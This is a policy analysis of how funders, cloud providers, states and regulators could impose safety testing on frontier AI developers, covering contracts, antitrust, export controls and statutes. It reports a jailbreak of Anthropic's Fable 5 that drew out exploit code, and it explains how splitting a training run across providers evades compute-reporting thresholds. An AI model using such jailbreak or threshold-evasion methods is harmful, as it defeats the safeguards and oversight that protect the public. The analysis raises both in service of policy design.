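The best information about these contracts comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

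The cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Formal control was weaker, since Amazon and Google reportedly held nonvoting shares in Anthropic and Microsoft had only an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. A company spokesperson said at the time that regular meetings would continue and cover safety and security.

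The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. One cloud company reasoned that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing or use it internally. That option makes a threat to withdraw computing more believable than NIH's threat to end a university's grants, because NIH can't recover the lost research by reselling the laboratory's time.

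In at least one partnership, the contract barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The reasons were commercial, but the same parties could have agreed to delay a release until after a safety test. The FTC staff describe no such term, though they were studying competition and might not have reported one.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI came closest to including a term about dangerous capabilities. From early in the partnership, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify OpenAI's decision. Microsoft's rights would last until 2032 and include models built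 after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" (Microsoft, 2025). If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it, limits on computing would apply, though these were far above what the leading models of the time had used. These terms restricted what Microsoft could do with the technology but didn't let it withhold anything from OpenAI if a model failed a test.

Six months later the companies simplified the agreement. OpenAI's (2026) summary lists no safety condition. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's "technology progress," which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI can also sell its products through any cloud provider, which leaves Microsoft with less leverage over it. Meanwhile, Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop,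 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11% of the total, in the quarter that ended in September 2026.

Staged payments have changed how a developer is organized. In March 2025 SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, and OpenAI finished restructuring in October. An investor could similarly hold back an installment until an outside tester had examined the next model. Amazon's commitments to Anthropic also include installments tied to milestones, according to the investor newsletter Augment Pulse. If the milestones are commercial, as they usually are in such deals, they reward growth and could make delaying a release more costly.

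### SpaceX's claim to a safety clause

One supplier has claimed the right to withdraw computing power from a developer whose AI causes harm. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, leased Anthropic a data center with about 220,000 chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the formal announcement did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract does. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called the arrangement a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

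This condition is a poor safety rule because it is too vague for Anthropic to know what it has to do, and the person judging its compliance runs a competitor. SpaceX may not need the clause anyway, because either company could end the original agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* pointed out that the short term lets SpaceX take the chips back to train its own models. Under the terms as later amended, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side can give notice before January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026).

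Such a supplier appears to have a lot of leverage under the compliance model. If SpaceX's chips supported a fifth of Anthropic's sales and took six months to replace, losing them would reduce sales by $8.1 billion at Anthropic's October rate of $81 billion a year. Anthropic would then accept a one-month release delay, at a cost of $675 million, if it thought there was more than an 8% chance that SpaceX would carry out a threat to withdraw the chips. The threshold was 27% when the threat was the loss of all Anthropic's public-sector income for five years.

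But SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion for every month the chips stood idle. It has a commercial reason to reclaim them if xAI needs them, and much less reason to reclaim them if Anthropic skipped a test.

### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

On November 17, 2023, four members of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider, had invested billions of dollars but had no vote, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors had to decide quickly how to use their influence.

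Investors began pressing for Altman's return within a day. According to *Forbes*, some hoped that Microsoft would withhold cloud computing credits, while researchers threatened to leave and investors threatened to sue. Withholding the credits would have been close to NIH's sanction, because a supplier would have cut off something the recipient can't work without, but its purpose was to reinstate an executive.

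Microsoft is not known to have withheld any credits, but its offer to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him was enough to bring him back. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company staying intact. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft received its observer seat soon afterwards.

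Accounts differ on the part safety played in Altman's removal. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whichever account is right, the investors acted before they could have known whether the board had good reasons. They wanted the company to carry on, and no investor is known to have asked for safety terms as part of the settlement.

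### Why investors tend to favor speed

Investors in a frontier developer have reasons for caution, since an accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a collapse in the share price. But they can lose only what their shares are worth, however much damage the company does.

Suppose a one-month delay for testing costs Anthropic $675 million and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The delay prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so society as a whole benefits from it. Anthropic's shareholders can't lose more than the $1.5 trillion at which the stock market first valued the company, so the delay saves them at most $150 million in expected losses. If they care only about money, they will oppose it.

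The law requires companies that sell shares to tell investors about risks to their investment, which differ from risks to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes a second prospectus covering risks to the public. This document would not stop a release by itself, but insurers, customers and courts could use it to hold the company to its statements.

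A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has a financial reason to want AI systems tested, even if testing lowers one developer's profits, because an AI system that shut down the power grid would hurt most of the fund's other investments. But the fund lacks control over the developer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share registration as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of share. He also calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could refuse money from any one investor who insisted on a strict condition.

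Competition strengthens the case for speed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. An investor who believed this would see a month's delay as a threat to the whole investment. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon and Google were also among the early investors with the most to gain from Anthropic's share sale.

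Insurers made recombinant DNA companies more careful in the 1970s, and they could do the same for AI companies by charging less to insure tested models. But in late 2025 some insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. Insurers that exclude these claims have no reason to inspect the models. Cloud providers also face little pressure to inspect them, because courts don't usually hold providers responsible for what a customer's software does.

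### Private funders in biology

Some private funders of biology have voluntarily adopted conditions that no AI investor is known to have matched. In 2005 the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity) and two public research councils began asking applicants whether someone could misuse their work, and told reviewers to consider the question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit working on nuclear and biological dangers, has since given funders guidance on biosecurity screening, and some have adopted it.

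The July 2026 federal policy doesn't stop a foundation from paying for the virologist's antibody experiment. But before paying, the foundation can ask whether the experiment might produce a virus that evades immunity, and then refuse the grant or require a safer design. This screening covers only the project the foundation pays for, and the virologist can look for another funder.

The foundation also loses very little by refusing. If it turns down a $2 million proposal, it still has the $2 million to spend on other research. An investor that refuses to back a leading AI developer gives up whatever profit it expected, and another investor buys the shares.

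A charity once tried to buy this kind of influence over a frontier developer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) pledged $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to be a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, after which OpenAI could easily manage without the charity's money. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

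### Antitrust limits on joint safety terms

An investor who is alone in insisting on safety testing may lose the deal. If all the large investors and cloud providers agreed to require it, developers could not avoid it by going elsewhere, but the agreement might break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

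A good motive doesn't necessarily protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said they could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition was harmful. Developers who agreed to delay their models because a race would make them careless would be making a similar argument.

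Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on September 18, 2026. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Similar public statements by executives are weak evidence of an agreement, because companies can reach the same view separately. But the suit could still discourage the companies from discussing safety with each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

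The legal risk matters because some developers won't slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's filing commits the company to admitting outside evaluators, but its other proposals for pacing development depend on the whole industry taking part.

The antitrust risk of joint safety work depends on what companies agree to do. They can probably share testing methods or warn each other about a dangerous flaw, as long as each decides for itself when to release a model and what to charge. A joint promise to delay releases is much riskier, and so is a pact among cloud providers to refuse certain customers, which a court could treat as a boycott. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

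The government can itself remove more of the antitrust risk. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and companies that follow them have a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment. Congress could also require cloud providers to refuse untested models, and they would then not need an agreement.

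### Cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes regulating AI through cloud providers, which would secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

A scheme of this kind might work as follows:

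1. The provider confirms who a customer is before renting out a large number of chips.
2. It estimates how much computing the customer uses and whether the work looks like training.
3. It reports any training run above a legal threshold to a regulator.
4. The regulator asks the developer for its safety tests.
5. If the developer refuses, the regulator orders the provider to suspend its computing.

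The second step uses information that providers largely collect already, for billing and maintenance. Suppose a customer uses 100,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The total is roughly 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold that President Biden set in an October 2023 order on reporting large training runs. Training also looks different from answering users' questions, because it keeps thousands of chips exchanging data steadily for weeks, while users' questions rise and fall with the time of day.

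The provider can't tell from these records what a model is able to do, what data the customer trained it on, or whether anyone has tested it. Inspecting the work itself would expose the customer's secrets, and encryption may prevent it. Customers can also hide the size of a run. If the customer in the example divided the work equally among four providers, each would count about 8 × 10²⁵ calculations and report nothing, so a regulator would need to combine their records to see the full run. A small amount of further training can make an existing model more dangerous without coming near any threshold.

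Two earlier cases suggest that providers can act fast once they know of a problem, but may not find it themselves. In January 2021 Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting it over posts encouraging violence, and did so about a day later. Parler was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records, including how much storage the unit used, and had not looked at the customer's content.

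The federal government and California have each tried to use cloud providers in this way. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing to train the biggest models, and to be able to shut that computing down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

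### When the provider is also a developer

The banking comparison works less well in AI because the leading cloud providers own shares in developers they supply. A provider that reported one of these developers would lose money on both its cloud sales and its shares. Banks also have a conflict of interest, even without owning their customers. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after failing for years to monitor its customers properly for money laundering.

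A provider could also be too strict with a rival. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all build their own models, and each could use a safety rule as an excuse to slow a competitor that rents its chips. The information a regulator wants would also be commercially useful to the provider. FTC staff warned that cloud companies might use what they learned from their partners to develop competing products, and found that one planned to train its own models on a partner's outputs.

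A law could reduce these problems by leaving less to the provider's judgment. It would require providers to send usage records straight to the regulator, keep them away from their own AI teams, and suspend a customer only on the regulator's order. Fines for failing to report would need to be larger than the profit from keeping the customer. The regulator could also check the records against electricity use or chip sales, so it wouldn't have to trust the provider completely.

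Government could enlist insurers in a similar way. Congress already requires the operators of nuclear reactors to carry liability insurance, and it could require the same of frontier developers. An insurer would want to see test results before setting a price. However, it would struggle to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. No insurer could pay for a $10 trillion loss either, so the policy would need an upper limit and would leave the worst risks uncovered.

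These arrangements don't give a regulator an independent intermediary at Google, which trains its models in its own data centers, because Google's cloud business would be reporting on Google. A legislature would have to require such a developer to do the testing and reporting itself.

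## Government powers over AI that do not depend on funding

A legislature can impose that duty even if the developer needs nothing from the government. If Congress required Google to test every frontier model and fined it for skipping a test, the requirement would apply whether or not Google had a federal grant, contract or lease. One can therefore object that the search for an equivalent to funding conditions is misplaced, because a government that can require or prohibit conduct by law doesn't need one.

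The history of biosafety supports this objection. NIH's funding condition took the place of a statute that Congress considered in 1977 but never passed. Where Congress did legislate, as with select agents, the government could stop dangerous work without threatening to withdraw a grant.

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so officials who want a model tested this year must use the powers they already hold. The Trump administration showed in 2026 how much it could do with those powers.

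### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

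Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could:

- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose the partners who get early access

The order contains little about funding. It directs the budget office to look for grant money for people developing AI tools that detect software flaws, and it attaches no safety terms to that money.

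Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or other permit for developing or releasing AI models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House, in a social media post, also denied that it was overseeing AI models and called that level of involvement "government overreach."

The disclaimer limits only how officials can read one section of the order, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

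### The export controls of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

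After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. A senior official complained that the company had responded recklessly to the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique from attackers.

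Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos again on June 26. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1. By then it had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests.

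Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) quickly, and supply staff and computing for joint research. It was already doing some of this. But President Biden's order on federal land had offered companies sites to build on in return for similar cooperation, while Lutnick had offered only an end to the restrictions.

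In the compliance model, such a letter can be as powerful as a threat to withdraw SpaceX's chips. If an order would shut off a fifth of Anthropic's sales for six months, a chance of just over 8% that the order is issued would again be enough to justify delaying a release by one month.

Export controls are an odd tool for AI safety, however, because they restrict foreigners' access. A developer that could verify its users' nationality could have complied with the letter while still serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a power grid. The letter stopped domestic use only because Anthropic had no such check.

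### Could a court have stopped the order?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But this one was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

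The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against items reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm raised two main difficulties:

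- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Using a model over the internet doesn't transfer a copy of it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote access to software wasn't an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now.

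Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. The lawsuit therefore didn't settle whether the order was lawful.

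A future challenger would face another obstacle because Congress exempted export controls from the general statute that lets people challenge agency decisions in court (govinfo). The exemption also removes the usual duty to invite public comment. A company can still try to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

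### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" but called it the best route to a wider release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

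If the 12-day wait cost OpenAI a tenth of its sales for that period, the company lost about $130 million at its third-quarter rate. It accepted the wait without a public order and with no grant or contract openly at stake. It had seen Anthropic lose its newest products two weeks earlier.

### Is this licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that none of the administration's steps amounted to licensing on its own, but that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that secrecy would let officials give one political party early access to a new model before an election,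 or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. He wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

Commentators with different politics have described the supposedly voluntary program in similar terms. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the model's release. It also voiced a suspicion that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

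The administration says the framework is voluntary and created no licensing requirement for releasing models, which is formally correct. The June 12 letter required a license for foreign access to two models for 18 days, and OpenAI agreed to a request. A developer that released a powerful model without telling anyone would not break any published federal licensing rule.

In practice, though, both companies waited for officials' approval before selling a finished product to the public, and requiring such approval is the main function of a license. The system lacks the published standard that helps license applicants know what they must meet. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

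The framework itself hasn't cleared this up. The administration finalized it in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*). In early November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

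### Statutes in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whoever finances it. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Switzerland's Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, just below the threshold.

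These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company sold at Anthropic's October rate for a full year, 3% of its sales would be about $2.4 billion, nearly as much as the $2.5 billion in public-sector income that it would lose over five years in the earlier example. The Commission can also order a model off the European market.

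Most of the Act's duties apply only once a developer puts a model on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside them. Biotechnology's product laws left the same gap in 1986.

California's SB 53 regulates some frontier AI developers whether or not they receive public funding. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a 2024 bill on large computing clusters, signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious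 dangers.

SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass any test, and it gives California no power to block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in in under seven minutes at its October sales rate. That may be enough to get companies to publish a plan, because publishing costs little and ignoring the law could embarrass them, but it wouldn't be enough to make a company delay a profitable model.

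The federal government has tried to weaken laws of this kind. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* reports that a December 2025 executive order sought to supersede state AI laws the administration considered restrictive. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so officials turned to lawsuits and funding conditions. The order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it judged too burdensome. At the time, the federal government had no funding condition that required AI companies to be safe.

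### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State officials obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025 without paying it or passing a law. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which can raise money from investors more easily. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to protect their assets. The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of both states not to object to the change.

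In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to OpenAI's restructuring, with conditions. The nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee would be able to halt the release of a model.

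OpenAI had a strong reason to accept because up to $20 billion of SoftBank's investment depended on the restructuring. That sum is about 30 times the cost of the one-month delay in the Anthropic example.

The approval is a counterexample to the claim that government supplies nothing else that developers depend on and that comes with safety terms. OpenAI needed the approval, no other body could give it, and its terms concerned the release of models. The terms applied to all of OpenAI's models, much as the NIH Guidelines apply to all relevant research at a university.

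This counterexample is narrow, though, because the attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they could use it fully only once. They have no similar leverage over Google or Anthropic, which were never charities. The safety committee could already delay releases before the agreement, so the attorneys general were partly preserving a safeguard that OpenAI had created itself. They also left the committee to decide what is dangerous.

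### Three ways to bind a developer

The table compares the NIH Guidelines with the two AI statutes and the June 12 letter.

| | Funding condition: NIH Guidelines | Statute: EU AI Act and SB 53 | Discretionary order: June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Institutions with relevant NIH funding, including their privately funded work | Developers above set thresholds, whoever finances them | One company and two models |
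| How clear the rule is | Detailed, with some room for local judgment | Published, but broad on what counts as enough testing | Clear about who could not have access, unclear about what would end the ban |
| How officials find breaches | Local committees, accident reports and complaints | Company reports and whistleblowers, plus the Commission's own investigations in Europe | The ban was easy to monitor, but officials learned of the original flaw from Amazon's research |
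| Sanction | Loss of NIH funding for this research, or a need for advance approval | Fines, and in Europe removal from the market | Fines and prison under export law |
| Can a court review it? | Yes, though claims may have to go to two different courts | Yes | Only on limited grounds |
| How easily can a new administration reverse it? | Fairly easily, by changing the Guidelines | With difficulty, because a legislature has to act | Very easily, with another letter |

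Executive action does worst on the last row. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the classified benchmark in Trump's June order could support a workable mandatory system and is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 AI order. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and the next president could revoke Trump's.

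A discretionary order is much faster than legislation. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and another two to start using fines to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Three years would be too long to wait if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. The United States could use a statute for ordinary releases and an emergency power for the rest.

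### Routine review inside the institution

The power to stop a release doesn't do everything that grant conditions did in biology. In the dengue example, the biosafety committee has to approve the work before it starts, whether or not NIH suspects a problem. Commerce stepped in only after Anthropic had finished the model, released it and learned that another company had found a flaw. Stepping in at that stage can't protect anyone from an accident during training, or from a model that a developer uses internally and never releases. The June framework should bring the government in somewhat earlier, but the order describes a benchmark only for cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing viruses might not qualify for review.

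Surveys found failings in the biosafety committees, but the committees did give thousands of ordinary experiments a reviewer who knew the laboratory. A cabinet secretary can't provide that kind of review by writing to one company.

Of these AI cases, OpenAI's safety committee most resembles a biosafety committee because it is a standing body inside the institution that can refuse approval. However, it reviews models rather than individual experiments, and none of its members are chosen to represent the surrounding community. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they govern these risks internally, but it allows employees to make all the decisions.

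A statute could go further and require every frontier developer to have a review committee with outside members. The Commerce Department might be able to require this without a new law if courts upheld its claim to control access to models. Export licenses often come with conditions, so the department could have licensed Fable 5 for foreign users on the condition that Anthropic set up such a committee and reported the committee's decisions. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement instead, and Anthropic's continuing commitments to the government are voluntary.
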